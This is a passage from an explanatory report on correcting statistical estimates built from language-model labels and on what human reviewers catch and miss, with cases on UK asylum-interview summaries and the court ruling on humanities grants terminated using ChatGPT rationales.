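The researchers tested it with GPT-4o on online requests, news headlines and news articles. The table shows results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means that the 500 labels were worth 650. The last column shows how often an interval based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the value calculated from all the human labels. It should have done so 90% of the time.

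| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random sample and *λ* = 1 | Model-only intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "our" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

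In two of the five cases, the unweighted correction was less precise than human labels alone. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels most closely in the global warming case, but using them alone gave a result in the wrong direction. A newer model would mainly change the size of the gains, because the correction doesn't rely on the model being accurate.

Gligorić and colleagues describe the unweighted version as Egami and colleagues' method, DSL. This understates what DSL does, because its trained predictions serve much the same purpose as the weight. Gligorić and colleagues' own method guarantees only that, given the cases people have labelled, the weight keeps the model's labels from making the estimate worse. If the confidence scores are misleading, the choice of cases can still be worse than a simple random draw.

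### Twenty-one ways to use human labels

Baumann and colleagues found wrong conclusions in 31% to 50% of tests with uncorrected labels. They also compared 21 ways of using 25 to 1,000 human labels. They chose the cases to label at random, by low confidence or by an active method like the one above. They used the human labels alone, substituted them for the model's labels on those cases, or applied a correction (DSL or confidence-driven inference). Where a method used a language model, they tried a random model, GPT-4o and whichever model did best on the human-labelled cases.

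With 100 human labels and no model, about 10% of tests found a difference that wasn't there. Replacing the model's labels with human ones for the checked cases and keeping the rest left the false-positive rate at 30% or more, because correcting 100 labels out of several thousand hardly changes the total. Confidence-driven inference brought false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced them considerably.

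The corrected analyses missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixtures, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels without any model did best, with an overall risk of about 20%. But when people could label only very few cases, adding labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk. Picking the best model for each task lowered it by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

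The rise in missed differences counts only partly against the corrections. If people label 100 records in the antibiotic example, 50 from each group, the standard error of the difference is nearly 10 points, and an ordinary test would miss a true difference of 20 points about 45% of the time. That is too little evidence to decide the question, and a wide confidence interval correctly reflects this. The uncorrected analysis misses fewer differences because it treats thousands of uncertain labels as facts, which is also why it finds so many differences that don't exist. Baumann and colleagues themselves call the rise an inherent statistical trade-off rather than a failure of the methods. In *Language Model Hacking*, Card argues that the fair comparison is between the corrected analysis and one that uses only the same number of human labels.

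By that comparison, however, DSL did slightly worse, which surprises Card because in theory it should usually do better. Card suspects that a few unusual cases distort the averages, and also mentions a study by Eddie Yang and others in which DSL became worthwhile only with about 800 to 1,000 human labels. Rare categories may also explain the result. Baumann and colleagues split every task, including one with 48 categories, into yes/no labels, which can make positives rare. As the 2% example shows, even a good classifier then adds little, and a small human sample gives DSL very few positives from which to learn its predictions.

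### Keeping the probabilities

A correction can make better use of a language model's output if the researcher stores the model's probabilities instead of a single label. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to give the probability of every category for news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They compared regressions that used those probabilities with regressions that used only the most likely category from the same answer.

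With an unweighted prediction-powered correction, the model's probabilities reduced the estimates' typical error by 3% to 21%. With DSL they reduced it by only 0.6% to 4%, presumably because DSL's trained predictions already make better use of a plain label. Without human correction, the probabilities helped in only five of nine comparisons. Even poorly calibrated probabilities help if people confirm a label more often when the model gives it 90% than when it gives it 55%.

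Their results confirm that the warning about unweighted corrections applies to models from 2026. For all three models, combining ordinary labels with an unweighted correction gave larger errors on the comments and the protest reports than using human labels alone. DSL with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine comparisons.

Correction doesn't always reduce error. On the protest reports, the typical error was 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points without correction and 4.1 to 4.4 with DSL. When the model's bias is small and human labels are few, correcting for the bias can add more error from noise than it removes. But on the news sentences, Qwen's uncorrected labels gave an error of 12.3 points, compared with 11.5 after DSL, and its uncorrected probabilities gave 16.8. A researcher needs human labels to tell which situation applies.

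### Correction without human labels

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, replace the human sample with three or more imperfect annotators, such as different language models. A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that annotator *j* is right with probability $a_j$ on both positive and negative cases, and that the annotators' errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $A_{jk}$ satisfies

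$$2A_{jk} - 1 = (2a_j - 1)(2a_k - 1)$$

The agreement rate between two annotators gives one equation with two unknown accuracies, but adding a third annotator gives three equations with three unknowns, which can be solved. If each pair agrees on 82% of cases, then (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64, where *a* is each annotator's accuracy, so each is 90% accurate. The researcher can use this accuracy to correct the estimate for errors that nobody has observed.

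This works only if the errors are independent. Suppose the annotators are still 90% accurate but share half of their errors, so that each pair agrees on 90% of cases. The same calculation now gives an accuracy of 94.7%, so it misses about half of the errors. Evidence that language models often make the same mistakes is a serious problem for this approach.

Egami and Shin relax the assumption. They allow annotators to share difficulties that come from observable features of the text, such as its length, style or complexity, as long as the errors are independent among texts with the same features. They recommend using models from different families and randomly chosen prompts. With more than three annotators, they can also test whether the pattern of agreement fits the assumption. This test can detect annotators that resemble each other more than the rest do, but not a misunderstanding that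 all of them share, because the method would treat it as the true label. For example, if every model counts scalp bruises as "intracranial bleeding", the corrected estimate will be the share of reports with either condition.

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tests labels by trying to rebuild the text from them. For example, a model labels a news passage "negative" and then writes new passages from that label. The label passes if the new passages resemble the original about as closely as they resemble each other. To guard against circular reasoning, two further tests require that the model label its own "negative" passages "negative" and that passages written from different labels differ clearly in meaning.

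The argument for doing without human labels is that they are also unreliable. Hansen cites fatigue, inconsistency and an estimate that 33% to 46% of online workers use language models for such tasks. But the tests can't detect the errors of a model that misreads texts in both directions and makes the opposite mistakes when it writes them. Hansen considers this highly unlikely, though it seems more likely if the model misunderstands a category, because it would read and write with the same misunderstanding. A model that counts scalp bruises as bleeding may well mention a scalp bruise when asked to write a report of a bleed. The method also doesn't produce error rates, so a researcher can use it to reject a model or a prompt but not to correct a prevalence estimate.

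### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction based on human labels moves the estimate towards what the annotators would have said. If people in the 2% example find every positive case but wrongly mark 1% of the negatives, their share is about 3%. More labels will make that figure more precise but won't correct the error. In *AraCrypto-ML*, the corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% with one annotator as the reference and 24.0% with the other. The first annotator had put 144 posts in the category "other or unclear", compared with 77 in the agreed labels. The corrected result therefore depends on how readily annotators decline to choose a label, and those who can't decline will pass on their own unsupported labels.

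Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 documents, with two annotators labelling a tenth of them and making some errors. They set the true effect to 1. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) with the annotators' majority label badly underestimated this effect, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 1,000 repetitions of each of three scenarios. The same labels gave an overall share that was wrong by less than one percentage point on average, so checking the total would not have revealed this error. Adding a second annotator didn't fix the estimate, because both annotators tended to mislabel the same difficult documents.

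Their remedy applies the DSL formula twice. An expert labels a random subset of the documents that the annotators labelled, about a quarter of them in two of the scenarios. The first correction uses the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, and the second uses those corrected labels to correct the language model's. The resulting confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. The typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, except in the hardest scenario, where the annotators' labels were too poor to reduce it.

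The expert should mostly label documents where the annotators disagree, but also some where they agree, because otherwise the errors that both annotators make will never be found. The expert's own errors still bias the result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists one way to save time, which is to have a strong language model draft the reference labels for people to verify. This doesn't help much with the bias, because the correction treats any error the reviewers miss as a true label.

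## What human reviewers catch and miss

When a language model's label affects someone's case, the organisation using the model usually answers criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. The US Department of Veterans Affairs said this about its cancelled contracts, and the UK Home Office says it about asylum claims. Whether this is a good answer depends on what the reviewer can see and do.

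### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer has to see the source text to catch a wrong label, because a wrong label or summary can look fine on its own. The reviewer also needs time to read the source, enough knowledge of the subject to recognise an error, and the authority to overrule the system. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, an expert with unlimited time can't tell that a summary left out a fact without seeing the original, and finding the omission doesn't help if someone else ignores the objection.

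Even under good conditions, reviewers miss some errors and change some labels that were right. For yes/no labels, let *e* be the share that is wrong before review, *c* the share of wrong labels that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct labels that the reviewer spoils. The share that is wrong after review is

$$e' = e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong labels and wrongly changes 3% of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the reviewer fixes 60 and introduces 27 new errors, leaving 67 wrong. If only 20 are wrong, the reviewer fixes 12 and introduces 29, leaving 37 wrong, nearly twice as many as before. This reviewer improves the labels only if more than about 4.8% of them are initially wrong. Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases works partly because errors are more common in those cases.

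In the formula, *c* is a fixed property of the reviewer, but seeing the model's label first may change how the reviewer judges the text.

### How suggestions change people's labels

The preregistered experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured this effect. Online workers labelled excerpts from community discussions in New York and Boston. The New York discussions were about vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the 20 possible labels included "mistrust or skepticism" and "basing decisions on data". The conference abstract gives 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, and a fuller version of the paper gives 410 annotators.

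Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without suggestions. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, both now long out of date. Some saw the suggestions as plain text, some saw the same text with a note that it came from AI, and some saw the suggested labels already highlighted. The table gives results for the New York excerpts with GPT-4's suggestions. Its last two rows compare the group that had no suggestions with the group that saw them as plain text.

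| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, with the majority's labels as the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 of 200 | 19 of 200 |

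People who received suggestions took longer, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. Some of the extra seconds may have been spent rating how helpful the suggestions were, which only this group had to do. The group also reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers.

GPT-4's labels were identical in both columns, so the rise in its F1 came entirely from the change in the human labels. Llama's score rose by a similar amount, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen Llama's suggestions. A team will therefore overrate a model if it tests the model against labels that people approved after seeing the model's suggestions. The corrections that use a sample of human labels will also be too small if the annotators saw the model's labels first, because the sample will contain fewer disagreements.

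The suggestions also changed a finding. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest label in the New York set, at 2% of excerpts. It rose to 9.5% with suggestions, level with "getting back to normal". A health department reading the labels made with suggestions might conclude that more statistics would persuade people to get vaccinated.

The researchers mixed in test questions with fairly clear answers, and people failed about 12% of them with or without suggestions, so carelessness doesn't explain the shift. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI also made little difference. Agreement between annotators, which researchers often take as a sign of reliable labels, rises when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

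It is less clear that the suggestions made the labels worse. People choosing from 20 labels may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. The unassisted annotators agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, so their majority vote was not a reliable standard. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (F1 of 0.62) than either did with that majority. The models may have correctly applied labels that people missed, or they may both have applied the categories in a similar way that differed from the annotators' use. The experiment had no expert labels to settle the question.

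The experiment also doesn't show how often a doctor or a caseworker would accept a wrong suggestion. The annotators had no special knowledge of the subject, the task was deliberately ambiguous, and the researchers didn't deliberately choose wrong suggestions. They note that experts may be harder to sway, and that showing the model's confidence or several alternatives might weaken the effect.

As a simple precaution, people can label a case before they see the model's answer, then look at the disagreements. In this experiment, labelling from scratch took no longer than reviewing. The physicians who checked *MedCalc-Bench* did something similar when they calculated disputed scores themselves. But independent labelling removes most of the saving from using a model, so it suits samples and high-stakes cases better than whole archives.

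### Summaries of asylum interviews

In the UK, Home Office officials decide whether to grant asylum. The transcript of a claimant's interview can run to 50 pages or more, and the Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense it. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about the claimant's country. An invented or missing fact in either summary could affect how the official reads the claim.

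The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots of both tools. In two eight-week phases in 2024, officials who received interview summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. The summaries saved 23 minutes per case, or 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Officials could still read much of the transcript in that time.

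Technical specialists checked every summary before any official received it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This is direct evidence that review can catch errors when qualified people compare every summary with its source.

When quality assessors reviewed a sample of the pilot's decisions, they upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the summaries neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions. But the officials had received only summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so the result applies to the tool combined with a full expert check. It doesn't show what would happen if officials also received the faulty 9% of summaries.

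None of the 11 officials interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decisions, but someone who had relied on one without noticing would give the same answer. In a survey of only 26 people, 77% said that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 42% said that it contained the right amount of information. Even after the specialists' check, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

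The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. An official who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for its source, and some interviewees said this was why they saved little time. Omissions are harder to catch. If a summary leaves out a claimant's arrest, for example, nothing in it prompts the official to check the transcript for one.

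### After the pilot

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by Open Rights Group in October 2026, reports that both tools use GPT-4o and that all asylum caseworkers have had the summary tool since April 2026. Home Office experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries the tool produced between April and July. Spot checks found a higher error rate than in the pilot. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, but its findings deserve attention because they draw on ministers' written answers and letters and on replies to freedom-of-information requests.

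Suppose the tool produces 10,000 summaries and 9% are faulty, as in the pilot. A reviewer who checks a random 0.3% would read 30 summaries and find, on average, about three of the 900 faulty ones. Thirty summaries are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely, because finding three faulty ones would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 27%. A larger sample would give a better estimate, but the officials would still receive nearly all of the faulty summaries.

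Open Rights Group also says there is no quality assurance for the summaries. This is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 0.3%, unless the group means that nobody routinely checks a summary before an official uses it. The higher error rate should also be read with some caution, because spot checks that focus on doubtful cases will find more errors than random ones.

The government replies that officials remain responsible. According to a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, officials cannot use the summary tool by itself to decide a claim. In an answer of 28 April, Home Office minister Norris (2026, *Asylum*) adds that both tools went through user testing and evaluation, and that officials can report problems to a dedicated inbox. Norris also describes the summary tool as "not yet fully operational", while Open Rights Group dates its rollout to all caseworkers to the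 same month. Both statements can be true if the rollout was still under way.

An inbox collects only the errors that officials notice. Claimants might notice others, since nobody knows better what was said in the interview. But Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell claimants when it uses AI to summarise their cases, so they have no reason to ask for a correction. The immigration-law site EIN reports that, according to a legal opinion the group commissioned, both tools create new text for the official to consider rather than simply indexing the existing material.

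This evidence does not prove that any asylum decision was wrong. An error in a summary can have no bearing on the claim, and an official who reads the transcript can correct one that does. Assessors in the pilot did not uphold some decisions, but they attributed none of these to the tool. The Home Office could test whether faulty summaries change decisions by having officials decide past cases with and without summaries that contain known errors.

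### Reviewing the humanities grants

In the humanities grants case, the people who knew enough to recognise errors were not the people with the power to act on them. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes the process in detail.

Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities first rated each grant awarded since January 2021 "high", "medium", "low" or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI and related subjects. Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. To find more grants to terminate, Fox gave ChatGPT the descriptions of grants that the agency's staff had marked "not applicable". ChatGPT was therefore used mainly on grants in which people who knew them had found no connection to DEI.

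Fox and Cavanaugh were in their twenties and had never managed grants or judged humanities projects. Cavanaugh testified that they read neither the applications nor the projects' websites, and called the short spreadsheet description "thorough". Fox's prompt didn't define "DEI", and he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

Some of the resulting labels were so obviously wrong that a reader with no special training could have questioned them. ChatGPT labelled a history of the plastics industry as DEI because the industry had influenced city officials on waste and building codes. That rationale summarises the description fairly but has nothing to do with DEI. A whaling museum's grant got the label because the museum planned an "inclusive" exhibition, and a project to digitise books with movable flaps got it for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

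Fox copied the answers into a "DEI Rationale" column in the lists of grants to terminate. According to ACLS, the agency's own staff had flagged some grants as at risk, and Fox simply marked all of those as DEI.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he still noticed a problem. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that projects should keep their funding if the rationale made clear they had no DEI component, but added that it was "your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. When lawyers later showed McDonald examples from the list, he agreed that several rationales didn't support the label, and said the one about flap books "mischaracterizes the grant".

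There was little time for argument, because Fox sent most of the termination notices about three weeks after DOGE first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and described the message as a tactic to speed things up. DOGE staff wrote the notices and typed McDonald's signature on them.

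Better labels might not have saved many of the grants. The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 awarded under the Biden administration survived, so ChatGPT's answers probably served more to justify the cancellations than to choose which grants to cut. Adam Wolfson, another senior official at the agency, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they also wanted to end grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

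### What the court decided

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. First, the terminations violated the First Amendment because the government withdrew money from private speakers over the viewpoints in their work. Second, they violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) quotes the finding that DOGE had used "the mere presence of particular, protected characteristics" to disqualify grants. Third, they were *ultra vires*, or beyond DOGE's legal powers, because Congress had never authorised DOGE to end the agency's grants.

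None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT having made a mistake. McMahon acknowledged that some of the grants touched on themes commonly associated with DEI, while others plainly did not. Ending either kind for its perceived viewpoint was unconstitutional. The ruling would have been the same if a flawless classifier, or a person carefully reading every application, had applied the same criterion.

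McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether a DEI rationale made sense. Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither Fox nor the government could name a case in which Fox had disagreed with a rationale and spared the grant. The government had therefore adopted the rationales as its own, so it could not blame ChatGPT for the classifications.

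Fox also defended some of the labels. He testified that ChatGPT had been right to label a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, because the film amplified "marginalized" voices. A reviewer who uses the same loose definition as the model will confirm its labels, however long the review takes.

The plaintiffs also argued that ending the grants all at once, without considering each one, was arbitrary. Of their arguments, this came closest to a complaint about missing review, but it isn't among the three grounds on which McMahon granted judgment. So the ruling doesn't establish a general legal duty to check a language model's labels.

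The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The case is before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

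### Telling review from approval

McMahon's reasoning suggests that any organisation could test its review process by counting, in its own records, how often reviewers overrule the model. If they never do so in a thousand cases, either the model is extraordinarily good or nobody is checking, whereas in ten cases the model may simply have been right. A moderate rate is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who changes 2% of labels may be catching nearly every error or only a fifth of them.

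Planting known errors can show what share of wrong labels reviewers catch. Someone who knows the correct labels adds 50 wrong ones to the reviewers' queue and removes them before anyone acts on them. If the reviewers correct 30, they catch about 60% of such errors, with a plausible range of 45% to 74%. Planting correct labels in the same way shows how many the reviewers wrongly change.

The test's reliability depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. A reviewer may spot a contract value with three extra zeros but miss a plausible diagnosis that belongs to the patient's father. The most realistic planted errors are ones the model has made. An organisation can collect these by having experts label a random sample of past cases from the source documents. Reviewers who work only from a summary will miss an error whenever the summary leaves out the fact needed to detect it,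 however carefully they read.
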